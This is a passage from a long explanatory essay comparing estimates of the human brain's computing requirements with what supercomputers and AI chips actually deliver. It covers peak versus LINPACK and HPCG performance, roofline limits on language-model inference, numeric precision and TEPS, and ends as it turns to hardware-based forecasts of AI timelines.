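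Carlsmith takes the result seriously but doesn't treat it as strong evidence. The network had to predict the timing of individual spikes very precisely, which may not matter for what the brain achieves. A smaller network might also have done as well. And even if predicting a neuron takes a large network, it wouldn't follow that the neuron can do everything the network can, just as a hurricane can't be used as a supercomputer even though predicting one takes a supercomputer.

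Carlsmith was right about the smaller network. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same detailed neuron with a network designed to resemble a neuron. It had fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, while the network from three years earlier had millions. If each of these numbers needs about two FLOP every millisecond, the whole brain would need roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a thousandth of the earlier figure. Both networks reproduced the same neuron, so most of the computation in the earlier estimate must have been due to the choice of network.

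A calculation that Carlsmith credits to Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, gives another reason to expect modest costs. Neurons collect their inputs on branches called dendrites, which can process signals before passing them on. Suppose that a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies a threshold rule that costs 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. If it instead has ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own rule, the total is

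10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP,

where the last two terms add up the branches' results and apply the final rule. The branching neuron can do more interesting things for only 11% more arithmetic. The saving depends on when the program does the work, though. If it has to recalculate every branch each millisecond, while the original budget covered only the moments when spikes arrived, the branches could multiply the cost a hundredfold or more.

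Carlsmith thinks that even the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than necessary, and so keeps 10¹⁷ as the top of the range. Neuroscientists have not agreed on this. Some whom Carlsmith consulted thought much simpler models would be enough, and others thought it was far too early to say.

### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec avoided the question of biological detail by starting from something computers could already do. The retina, the thin sheet of neural tissue at the back of the eye, processes an image before about a million nerve fibres carry the results to the brain. Moravec treated each fibre as reporting on edges and movement in one small patch of the view. In his experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement took about 100 calculations. He assumed that the retina does this ten times a second, since people can't tell separate images apart much faster than that:

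1,000,000 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second.

The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina. Moravec rounded this up to 100,000 and arrived at 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain.

This method is appealing because it compares the brain with working programs. But the retina does more than detect edges and movement. Carlsmith notes that it can also anticipate where a moving object will be, signal that an expected flash hasn't appeared, and adjust to changes in light. Since Moravec made his estimate, researchers have trained neural networks to predict the spikes of a retina's output cells. Carlsmith roughly scales two such networks up to the whole retina and gets 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure.

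Some of that gap must arise because reproducing a cell's exact pattern of spikes is harder than finding edges, which is what Moravec wanted a program to do. Carlsmith also suspects that the networks are wasteful. An image classifier of the same period used about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to name the main object in a much larger colour picture ten times a second, a task in which finding edges is only an early step.

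Scaling from the retina to the brain adds as much uncertainty as estimating the retina's computation does. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, uses about 4,000 times as much energy and has 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Estimates of relative weight also differ, because one source lists the retina at 0.02 grams and figures in another imply 0.4 grams. Applying this range of factors to Moravec's retina estimate gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain, and applying it to the neural-network estimates gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

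Anders Sandberg, a researcher on brain emulation, told Moravec that he should have scaled by the number of neurons, which would have lowered his result to 10¹² or 10¹³. Moravec replied that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, so scaling by neuron count underrates the rest of the brain. Both positions are reasonable, and to decide between them we would have to know how much useful work an average neuron does elsewhere in the brain, which is roughly what the calculation was meant to estimate.

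### Drexler's narrow tasks

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, applied similar reasoning in 2019 to tasks that AI systems could already do about as well as people. He divided the FLOP/s a system needs by the share of brain activity he thought people devote to the same task. Baidu's speech recogniser, Deep Speech 2, needed about 10⁹ FLOP/s. If understanding speech takes at least 0.1% of the brain's activity, the whole brain is equivalent to at most 10¹² FLOP/s. Google's translation system needed about 10¹¹ FLOP/s to translate a sentence every second, which gives 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain if translation takes 1% of its activity. According to AI Impacts, Drexler concluded from several such comparisons that the brain's "basic functional capacity" is less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

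Measuring how much computing a machine needs for a task is fairly easy, but estimating what share of the brain does the same task is mostly guesswork, and an error in either figure changes the answer just as much. Brain regions also do more than one job. In mice, the same neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to handle sight, respond both to what the animal sees and to how it is moving.

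Carlsmith tried the method on sight. The image classifier mentioned above needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s when it runs at a human pace. The image classifiers of 2020 were worse than people in several ways, such as coping with unfamiliar kinds of photograph, so Carlsmith multiplied the cost by between 10 and 1,000 to make up for this. The upper multiplier came, Carlsmith admits, "out of thin air". For the brain's share, Carlsmith considered values from 1% of the primary visual cortex to 10% of the whole visual cortex. The lowest combination gives

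10¹⁰ × 10 ÷ 1% = 10¹³ FLOP/s,

and the highest gives about 3 × 10¹⁷.

Carlsmith doubts that the brain's share is a meaningful quantity, and compares it to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" If this is right, better measurements of the brain won't make the method much more reliable. Carlsmith still considers the method weak evidence that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s isn't far too low. An estimate well above 10¹⁷ would require assuming that the classifier does only about a thousandth of the work needed to replace 1% of the primary visual cortex.

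### Sandberg and Bostrom's emulations

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom were interested in something more ambitious, a software copy of a particular person's brain. Their 2008 study of brain emulation has no single figure, because the cost depends on how much of the brain's machinery the copy has to include. AI Impacts lists the three levels that participants at a workshop considered most plausible:

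- 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons.
- 10²² FLOP/s for a copy that also follows the electrical behaviour within each neuron.
- 10²⁵ FLOP/s for one that also follows the chemicals involved in the cells' metabolism.

Sandberg and Bostrom's full list of estimates runs from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a model of whole populations of neurons, to 10⁴³, for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. Carlsmith notices an error in their 10¹⁸ figure. Their usual method would multiply 10¹⁵ parts by 10 FLOP per step and 1,000 steps per second, which gives 10¹⁹. This tenfold difference is small compared with the list's range of 28 powers of ten.

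A 2013 simulation gives some idea of how much computing such a copy needs in practice. Researchers in Japan and Germany used the K computer, a supercomputer capable of about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, to simulate a network of 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses. The network had about 2% as many neurons as the brain, and the computer needed about 40 minutes to simulate one second of its activity.

The K computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of network activity, which is 2,400 times slower than a brain. In that time it could have performed up to 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The synapse formula, with one spike per second and one FLOP per spike, gives only 10¹³ FLOP for the same network, about two million times less than the machine had available. If the arithmetic grew in proportion to the network, one fifty times larger would take about 10²¹ FLOP for each simulated second.

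The simulation and the formula differ so much because the formula leaves out much of what the simulation did, including updating each neuron in tiny time steps, storing the state of every synapse and passing spikes between more than 80,000 processors. Many of the arithmetic units were probably waiting for data much of the time, so 10²¹ is a generous upper limit on the operations this program would use for a whole brain.

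On Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, modelling neurons down to the chemistry of metabolism, rather than only their spikes, takes 10⁷ times as much computation, which would turn the K computer's 40 minutes into about 760 years. A coarser model, with a single number for each group of neurons, would have been much faster. The simulation can't show which level of detail is right. The researchers connected the neurons at random to test their software, so the network had no task on which to compare it with a less detailed version.

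### Dettmers's convolutional neurons

Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, made one of the higher estimates, 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, in a 2015 blog post. Dettmers thought Kurzweil's method was out of date because it treats neurons as little more than switches, while new experiments had shown that dendrites produce their own spikes. Dettmers therefore modelled each neuron as a small convolutional network, a type of program common in image recognition that slides a grid of weights, called a filter, across its input.

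The amount of computation depends mostly on the size of the filter. For a granule cell, the most common type of neuron, Dettmers assumed four dendrites with three branches each. People take about 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object, which is 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video, so Dettmers gave the filter five time steps. This gives the filter 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 weights. The filter for a Purkinje cell, which has about 1,000 dendrites with 10 branches each, has 10 × 1,000 × 5 = 50,000. Both types of cell are in the cerebellum, which is at the back of the brain and contains most of the brain's neurons. Dettmers thought that almost all of the brain's computation happens there.

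That last claim is hard to believe. According to Carlsmith, the cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons but only about 10% of its mass, and uses less than 10% of its energy. It would be strange if nearly all of the brain's computation used so little energy. A few people are born without a cerebellum, and in some reported cases their intelligence is only mildly affected. Carlsmith still wouldn't leave the cerebellum out, since some skills probably depend on it.

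Dettmers called the figure a lower bound because it leaves out learning, changes in gene activity, and glia, the brain's other main type of cell. However, it is a lower bound only if the work of the modelled parts can't be done with less arithmetic. Dettmers acknowledged that brain simulations use a method that needs much less arithmetic than convolution, but preferred convolution because it lets a model learn useful weights. That may be a good reason to choose convolution, but it doesn't show that the brain's work requires so much arithmetic.

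Dettmers replied to this kind of objection that a brain uses so much energy that evolution must have optimised it ruthlessly, and that it is "rather naïve" to expect human engineers to manage with much less computation. But evolution was limited to slow, unreliable cells that had to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and engineers don't face those limits. The best design under those conditions may be a poor guide to how much arithmetic a computer needs.

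### An upper limit from physics

Carlsmith's third method uses the brain's energy supply to look for a ceiling. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, sets a minimum amount of heat that a device must give off whenever it erases one bit of information. At body temperature, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain that runs on 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, can therefore erase at most

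20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

An ordinary FLOP takes in two numbers and outputs one, so it erases at least one number's worth of bits. With 8-bit numbers, which Carlsmith guesses are precise enough for modelling synapses, 20 watts could power at most about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

This ceiling isn't firm, because the brain doesn't perform ordinary FLOP. In theory, a device can carry out a complicated computation while erasing hardly any bits, by keeping enough information to run every step backwards. A computer might need many FLOP to replace such a process. The physicists whom Carlsmith consulted mostly doubted that brains work anything like this. One spike gives off more than ten billion times Landauer's minimum, so the brain doesn't seem to avoid waste. Carlsmith's view that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is unlikely to be necessary rests on the physicists' judgement as well as Landauer's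 principle.

The fourth method compares how much communication happens inside the brain and inside computers, and AI Impacts used it to estimate about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check this method and gave the most weight to counting signals. The figure Carlsmith judged more likely than not to be enough, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, is therefore roughly the middle of the range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. It also reflects Carlsmith's view that the arguments that this range is too high are better than the arguments that it is too low.

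### What the figures take for granted

The estimates disagree partly because their authors were not all trying to find the same thing.

| Estimate | What it models | Learning | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Edge and motion detection | Left out | Same abilities |
| Kurzweil (10¹⁶) | Signals at synapses | No separate allowance | Not entirely clear |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Spikes, currents or chemistry | Needed for a faithful copy | A copy of a brain |
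| Drexler | Results on narrow tasks | Left out | Same abilities |
| Dettmers | Signals within and between neurons | Left out | The brain's way of processing information |
| Carlsmith | Signals between cells | Up to 100 FLOP per spike | Same abilities |

Anyone who counts the brain's parts has to assume that some biological details matter and others don't. Carlsmith shows how large the error can be by applying the method to a V100 chip as if nobody knew how it worked. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors, and its clock ticks about 10⁹ times a second. At one FLOP per transistor per tick, the estimate is 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the chip performs 10¹⁴. The estimate is 200,000 times too high because a single FLOP takes thousands of transistors working together. Neurons may work together in a similar way. One analysis found that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varied in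 only about ten independent ways, in which case modeling every neuron would be mostly redundant.

A model can also be too simple for extra speed to help. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. As of 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Computers were easily fast enough, but researchers didn't know enough about what the worm's neurons do.

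The worm also shows how much depends on assuming that somebody has the right software. Every figure in the table is for running a suitable program and excludes the computation needed to find one, such as the compute used to train a modern AI system.

Memory can also limit a simulation. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the weights of all the synapses in his large brain simulation. He didn't have that much, so his program recalculated the brain's connections at every step, and the extra arithmetic made the simulation much slower. Carlsmith's figures assume that memory and communication never slow the computation down.

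Learning is harder to account for. Moravec started from the retina, which probably changes much less with experience than the rest of the brain, and Drexler used systems whose weights were fixed after training. A machine with the computing power they estimated might match a person's existing skills but be unable to learn new ones. Carlsmith includes learning because it is one of the things brains do. A common rule for adjusting synapses, based on the activity of the neurons on both sides, takes perhaps three to five FLOP per adjustment. The usual method for training artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. Carlsmith's 100 FLOP per spike would cover either, but nobody knows which rule the brain uses, and one of the neuroscientists consulted thought the brain might also adjust its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses.

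Sandberg and Bostrom wanted a copy of the brain that works the way the original does. Carlsmith required only that a machine produce suitable outputs from the same inputs, by any method. This is a much easier target, which is one reason Carlsmith's figures are lower.

Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is an estimate of how much computing would be enough to match the brain, not a measurement of how many FLOP/s the brain performs. Carlsmith compares the project to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. By studying the steel bridge, an engineer might become confident that 100,000 bricks would be enough. A better design might need far fewer, and it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to. The same difficulty arises with mental arithmetic. A person may need several minutes and a vast number of spikes to multiply two ten-digit numbers in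 their head, which a computer can do in one FLOP. By this measure, the brain performs less than 0.01 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith also gives time limits for his examples of the brain's tasks, such as an hour to solve a difficult software problem or a week to review a scientific paper. These limits make a rate necessary, because a slow thinker running the same program would write an equally good review but miss the deadline. A brain-equivalence figure is therefore an estimate of how fast a machine must be to keep up with a person, assuming it already has a program that can do the work.

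## What a machine's peak rating leaves out

Even with the right program and a high enough rating, a machine might not keep up with a person, because most programs run well below the rated speed. The gap varies by program. LineShine, the supercomputer at the top of the TOP500 list, has reached 7.92 exaflop/s on one standard test but only 0.022 exaflop/s on another, a 360-fold difference.

### Peak rate, LINPACK and HPCG

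Engineers can calculate a peak rate without running the machine, so TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes it as a "paper computation". No program can exceed this rate, and many run far below it.

The TOP500 ranking instead uses speed measured on a test called LINPACK, which became a standard partly by accident. In 1979, the manual for a mathematical software package listed how long 23 computers took to solve one problem, so that users could estimate how long their own problems would take. People kept adding computers to the list, more or less as a hobby.

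In the LINPACK test, a machine solves n equations in n unknowns. When n is 2, the equations might be x + y = 5 and x − y = 1. The machine subtracts multiples of one equation from the others to remove the unknowns one by one, then works backwards to find their values. The equations are "dense", meaning that practically every unknown appears in every equation. Solving them this way takes about ⅔n³ FLOP, so the machine's score is

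⅔n³ ÷ (time taken in seconds).

Ten million equations would take about 6.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or five minutes at LineShine's measured speed.

TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* forbids some shortcuts, including Strassen's method, which multiplies large tables of numbers in fewer steps than usual. A machine that used it could finish sooner, but the formula would count operations the machine had never performed. The rule makes sense if the aim is to measure a rate of arithmetic, but it also means that a LINPACK score doesn't reflect the benefit of a better method, which is often the quickest way to an answer.

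LINPACK keeps a machine's arithmetic units unusually busy. Ten million dense equations contain 10¹⁴ coefficients (the numbers that multiply the unknowns), and each is used in several million operations on average. The machine can therefore do many operations on each block of coefficients it fetches from memory before fetching the next.

Many scientific programs do much less arithmetic on each number they fetch than the LINPACK test does. Jack Dongarra, who introduced the test, came to think it was steering designers in the wrong direction. In *Toward a New Metric for Ranking High Performance Computing Systems*, Dongarra and Heroux (2013) gave the example of Titan, the top-ranked machine of November 2012. Titan's graphics chips did all the arithmetic for its LINPACK score. But scientists who moved their programs to Titan typically began by running them on its ordinary processors, which had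 only a supporting role in the test.

Dongarra and Heroux proposed a second test, High Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG). It also solves equations, but they are "sparse". Each unknown belongs to a point in a three-dimensional grid and is linked only to the unknowns at neighboring points, so an equation has at most 27 nonzero coefficients, however large the grid. The machine starts with a guess and improves it in repeated passes. In the main step of each pass, it fetches each coefficient and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. *Understanding HPC Benchmark Performance on Intel Broadwell and Cascade Lake Processors* (2020) therefore treats HPCG as mainly a test of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can move data to and from memory.

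LineShine's peak rate is 2,736 petaflop/s, where a petaflop/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. It reached 2,198 on LINPACK and 22 on HPCG, which is 0.8% of its peak. The scores in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) show that this is not unusual:

| Machine | LINPACK (petaflop/s) | HPCG (petaflop/s) | HPCG as a share of LINPACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 22.0 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.4 | 1.0% |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 14.1 | 1.0% |
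| Aurora | 1,012 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku | 442 | 16.0 | 3.6% |

Fugaku has a quarter of El Capitan's LINPACK score but nearly matches it on HPCG. Their TOP500 ranks are therefore very little help in choosing between them for this kind of work. LineShine kept its lead on HPCG in November with the same score, according to Xinhua.

### A brain-sized simulation on LineShine

Carlsmith estimates a brain's work at one petaflop/s. LineShine's LINPACK score is about 2,200 times that, but its HPCG score is only 22 times that. A program that imitates the brain's wiring seems to resemble HPCG more than LINPACK.

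Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated a network of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of a human brain, on 18,432 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes. (A node is a unit with its own processors and memory.) The program sustained 24.44 petaflop/s. Each node has a peak rate of about 120.6 trillion FLOP/s, so the program used

24.44 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (18,432 × 120.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1%

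of the arithmetic available.

Communication was one reason. When a simulated neuron fires, the program has to send messages to neurons on thousands of other parts of the machine, and these messages average only 357 bytes. LineShine's links work best with packets of several thousand bytes, so sending each message separately would use only about 4% of a link's capacity. Feng and colleagues therefore bundled messages that were going the same way. They also had too many synapses to store comfortably, so they recomputed connections when needed, as Izhikevich had done in his simulation.

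LineShine's apparent surplus over Carlsmith's figure is therefore about ninety times smaller on this program than on LINPACK. But Carlsmith's figure allows for any program that does what a brain does, and one designed around the machine's strengths might use far more of its peak speed. The simulation measures how well LineShine suits one way of imitating a brain, and there may be more efficient ways to get the same abilities.

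### The roofline model

The roofline model is a simple way to estimate how much of a peak rate a program can use. It compares the machine's arithmetic speed with the speed at which it can supply data. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give it as

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of P and B × I,

where P is the peak rate, B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I is the number of FLOP the program performs for each byte it moves. On a graph, the limit rises with I until it meets the flat ceiling at P, which looks like a roof. Below the meeting point, at I = P/B, extra arithmetic units are useless because they would only wait for data.

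The model's estimate of LineShine's HPCG score is fairly close. Each coefficient takes 8 bytes, plus perhaps 4 to record its position, and the machine performs two operations with it, so I is about 2/12 operations per byte. Each node can read about 8 terabytes (8 × 10¹² bytes) per second from its fastest memory. Multiplying this by 2/12 and by 22,680 nodes gives about 30 petaflop/s. The actual score was 22 petaflop/s, so memory bandwidth accounts for most of the gap between HPCG and the peak rate.

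Language models such as those behind AI chatbots run into the same limit. A model of this kind writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each token depends on the ones before it. To produce each token, it has to use essentially all its parameters, the numbers that developers adjusted during training. (Some models use only a selection of their parameters for each token, but we can ignore them here.)

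Suppose that a model has 70 billion parameters stored in two bytes each, so that they take up 140 gigabytes. The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, can read 3.35 terabytes per second, and its peak rate for two-byte numbers is 989 trillion FLOP/s. If one person is using the model, the chip has to read all 140 gigabytes for every token, so it can produce at most

3,350 gigabytes per second ÷ 140 gigabytes ≈ 24 tokens per second.

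Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 140 billion FLOP per token. At 24 tokens per second, the chip performs about 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.34% of its peak. Its arithmetic intensity, I, is 1 FLOP per byte, and by the roofline model it would need about 295 to keep its arithmetic units busy.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so in practice the model would need at least two chips. If each chip held half the parameters and both read their halves simultaneously, the model could produce its answer up to twice as fast, but each chip would still use no more than 0.34% of its peak.

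Even 24 tokens per second is a best case, because it assumes that the chip always reads at full bandwidth. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports tests of an older Nvidia chip, the A100, running a model with 8 billion parameters. With about 2,000 tokens of text to take into account, the chip needed 19.3 milliseconds per token, although reading the data at full bandwidth would take only 8 milliseconds. With 16,000 tokens, it ran at about a fifth of the speed its bandwidth would allow.

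The chip is much busier while it reads the user's question. All the words of the question are available at once, so it can fetch a parameter and apply it to all of them. As Patel and Singh explain, the chip usually reaches its arithmetic limit in this phase and has to wait for memory only while writing the answer. The same chip running the same model can therefore drop from near its peak rate to a third of a percent of it within moments.

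### Sixty-four users at once

An operator can make better use of the chip by serving many people together. If 64 people are waiting for answers, the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for all 64, so it performs 64 FLOP per byte instead of one. Reading the 140 gigabytes still takes about 42 milliseconds, but each read now produces 64 tokens. Total throughput rises from 24 tokens per second to about 1,530. Each person still gets 24 tokens per second, and an answer of 512 tokens still takes 21 seconds.

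In practice, sharing the chip makes each answer somewhat slower. The model keeps notes on the text so far, known as the key-value cache, and has to reread them for every new token. Each user has a separate cache, so the chip can't share that reading between users. For a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama 3 family, Patel and Singh put the cache at 1.3 gigabytes for a text of about 4,000 tokens. Sixty-four such caches add 83 gigabytes to every step, which cuts each person's rate to 15 tokens per second and the total to about 960. (This also assumes enough memory to hold everything.)

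*LIMINAL* (2025) found the same limit in larger models. With 32 users, Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 performed only about 42 FLOP per byte, and DeepSeek V3 about 90, so bandwidth still limited their speed.

The roofline calculation also makes it easy to see what a newer chip would change. Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications*, list the peak rates and bandwidths of several generations of Nvidia chips. With the H100 added, and enough memory assumed in every case, the limits for one user of the 70-billion-parameter model are:

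| Chip | Peak rate for two-byte numbers (trillion FLOP/s) | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Tokens per second | Share of peak used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | 0.9 | 6 | 0.72% |
| A100 | 312 | 2.0 | 14 | 0.64% |
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 24 | 0.34% |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 34 | 0.49% |
| B200 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 57 | 0.36% |

The H100 and H200 have the same peak rate, but the H200 could produce an answer 43% faster because it has faster memory. Between the V100 and the B200, the peak rate rose eighteenfold but the speed of a single answer rose only ninefold, so judging by FLOP/s alone would overstate the speedup by a factor of two.

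Software can also speed up answers on the same chip. Storing each parameter in one byte instead of two halves the data the chip must read, which doubles the limit on speed. Another method uses a small model to predict the next few tokens and the large model to check them in a single pass. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the speedup from this method at two to three times. A user would notice the faster answers, though neither method raises the chip's bandwidth or its two-byte peak rate.

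### Numbers of different lengths

A machine's rating also depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. A 64-bit number has about 16 significant digits, and a 16-bit number has about three. A TOP500 score counts only 64-bit operations, since engineers and scientists often need the accuracy. AI systems usually work well enough with much less, and chipmakers have concentrated on the shorter numbers these systems use.

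The V100's peak of about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is for 16-bit numbers. At that rate, it was a slow thinker, taking ten seconds to do one second of a brain's work. For 64-bit numbers, Dongarra and colleagues list only 7.8 × 10¹² FLOP/s. If the brain's program needed that much precision, the V100 would take more than two minutes to do the same work.

The B200's peak for 16-bit numbers is 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, but only in special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. Its general-purpose circuits peak at 80 trillion. Compared with the older H200, the B200's peak is more than twice as high for 16-bit numbers but 40% lower for 64-bit numbers, at 40 trillion against 67 trillion.

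Peak ratings from different years can mislead when they are for numbers of different lengths. Comparing the V100's 64-bit rating with the B200's 16-bit rating would make chips appear to have become 288 times faster. The real improvement is fivefold for 64-bit numbers and eighteenfold for 16-bit ones.

Supercomputers can change rank in the same way. A test called HPL-MxP lets a machine do most of the LINPACK problem with short numbers and then correct the result. El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflop/s on it, according to TOP500, and LineShine, which has no special circuits for short numbers, reached 7.92. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports that a Japanese cluster built for AI reached about 340 petaflop/s on HPL-MxP and 0.396 on HPCG. The first score is about 340 times Carlsmith's figure for the brain, and the second is less than half of it.

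Nobody knows what precision a machine would need to do the brain's work. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be enough for synapses. If so, a 64-bit rating understates how fast a machine could do that work. The memory limit makes the rating overstate the speed, so the two errors may partly cancel out.

### Utilisation in training

Training keeps chips much busier than answering one person does, because developers feed a model many tokens at once and a chip can use each parameter it fetches for many of them. Google reported in 2022 that training its PaLM model used about 46% of the chips' peak rate. Meta reported 38% to 43% in 2024 for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Part of the shortfall comes from chips in a large cluster waiting for one another's results.

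At 40% utilisation, multiplying the chips' peak rate by the length of the training run would overstate the training compute by a factor of 2.5. That matters for a precise estimate, but it is much smaller than the factor of about 300 between a chip's peak rate and the rate at which it does arithmetic when serving a single user. Peak ratings are therefore a much better guide to how much training a cluster can do than to how quickly the finished model will answer.

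### Counting connections followed

Since moving data often limits a machine, it may make more sense to compare brains and computers by how fast they move it. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* does this with traversed edges per second, or TEPS. The measure comes from a test in which a computer searches a very large network of points joined at random by links, or edges. The computer starts from one point, finds all the points linked to it, then all the points linked to those, and so on. Its score is the number of links it follows per second. The test needs hardly any arithmetic, but the computer constantly has to fetch data from unpredictable places in memory.

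The brain can't take this test either, but it is already a network, with neurons as points and synapses as links. AI Impacts counts each spike that arrives at a synapse as one link followed:

TEPS = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse.

The brain has 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, and its neurons fire 0.1 to 2 times per second, which gives it a score between 0.18 × 10¹⁴ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Sequoia, the highest-scoring computer in November 2014, had reached 0.23 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) concluded that the brain was one to thirty times as powerful as Sequoia by this measure.

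The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Most of the communication that matters happens between neurons. If the signals within a neuron also matter, the estimate is too low.
- Following one link is equivalent to delivering one spike. The exact timing of a spike may carry extra information, though one of the estimate's authors expected this to make less than a twofold difference.
- Synapses carry spikes as often as the average neuron fires. This would be wrong if the busiest neurons had unusually many or few synapses.
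- The test's network is similar enough to the brain's. Its points have about 32 links each, while neurons have several thousand. On the other hand, random links are probably harder to follow than the brain's more local ones.

TEPS is only partly independent of estimates based on computation, although AI Impacts describes it as a "relatively independent" complement to them. It uses a new test for the computer, but its formula for the brain is the synapse-counting formula from the FLOP/s estimates without the last term, FLOP per spike. An error in the number of synapses or the firing rate would therefore affect both estimates in the same way.

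The TEPS estimate leaves out FLOP per spike, the most disputed of the three inputs, and its range spans only a factor of about 36. But what a neuron does with a spike still matters. If each spike requires 100 FLOP of further work, a computer could deliver spikes as fast as a brain does and still fall far behind on the arithmetic. TEPS would not measure that shortfall, just as FLOP/s does not measure a shortage of bandwidth.

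AI Impacts argues that communication is probably the brain's bottleneck, because the brain devotes at least 10% of its energy and a good deal of its mass to it, and presumably wouldn't have evolved to do so if communication had little value. This is decent evidence that communication is worth the resources it takes, but the brain devotes a lot of resources to other things too, and the same reasoning would make each of them a bottleneck. The simulation on LineShine is better evidence that communication is a bottleneck, at least for programs that imitate the brain's wiring, because much of the effort in designing it went into delivering spikes.

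TEPS looks like a poor guide to how well a machine would run language models. Running one involves reading its parameters in long, orderly blocks, which requires high bandwidth, whereas the TEPS test measures how quickly a machine can access scattered items. A machine could be good at one and mediocre at the other. TEPS therefore replaces a bias towards arithmetic with a bias towards a particular kind of communication.

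FLOP/s and TEPS are more useful as separate requirements than as competing measures. Suppose a brain-like program needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 10¹⁴ TEPS to keep up with a person. A machine with 10¹⁸ FLOP/s but only 10¹³ TEPS would have a thousand times the arithmetic speed it needs, but would run the program at a tenth of human speed.

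## Forecasting AI from computing power: the argument, its critics and the record

People who forecast AI from hardware can accept that speed is not intelligence and that a supercomputer without a program does nothing, because their argument is about when somebody will write the program. Researchers find out which ideas work by running them, so they can try thousands of ideas that take an hour each but very few that take a year. Cheap computing also makes crude methods practical when they would otherwise be too slow. If this argument is right, the right methods will tend to turn up soon after computers can run them, and anyone who can forecast the price of computing can roughly forecast AI.

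The history of neural networks supports this. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* points out that researchers proposed many of the designs behind modern AI decades earlier, but that these became competitive only when far more computing power was available.

Forecasters have drawn very different dates from the argument. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky 2021), an attack on the whole approach, starts with Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec put the brain at 10¹³ operations per second and expected human-level AI by about 2010. By 1999 he had raised the brain figure tenfold and expected machines to start rivalling people by 2050. Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and calculated that a $1,000 computer would match it in 2023. *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) gives Kurzweil's date for human-level AI as 2030.

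In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton drew a related lesson from seventy years of AI research. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers had tried to build human knowledge of the task into their programs. This helped at first, but general search and learning methods that could use ever more computation eventually did much better.

Sutton's examples are all cases in which somebody had found a method that kept improving with more computation. In 2007 the leading entry in a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings combined 107 separate models. Yudkowsky recalls that nobody then had a standard way to turn much more computation into better results, because wider neural networks didn't help much and deeper ones didn't work. Researchers first had to find one, and nobody could have predicted from a graph of computing prices when they would.

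### From a brain figure to a date

The most detailed forecast of this kind came from Open Philanthropy, which had also commissioned Carlsmith's study of the brain. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as much effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated the computation needed to train a machine that works as well as a brain, whereas Moravec had compared machines with the computation needed to run a brain.

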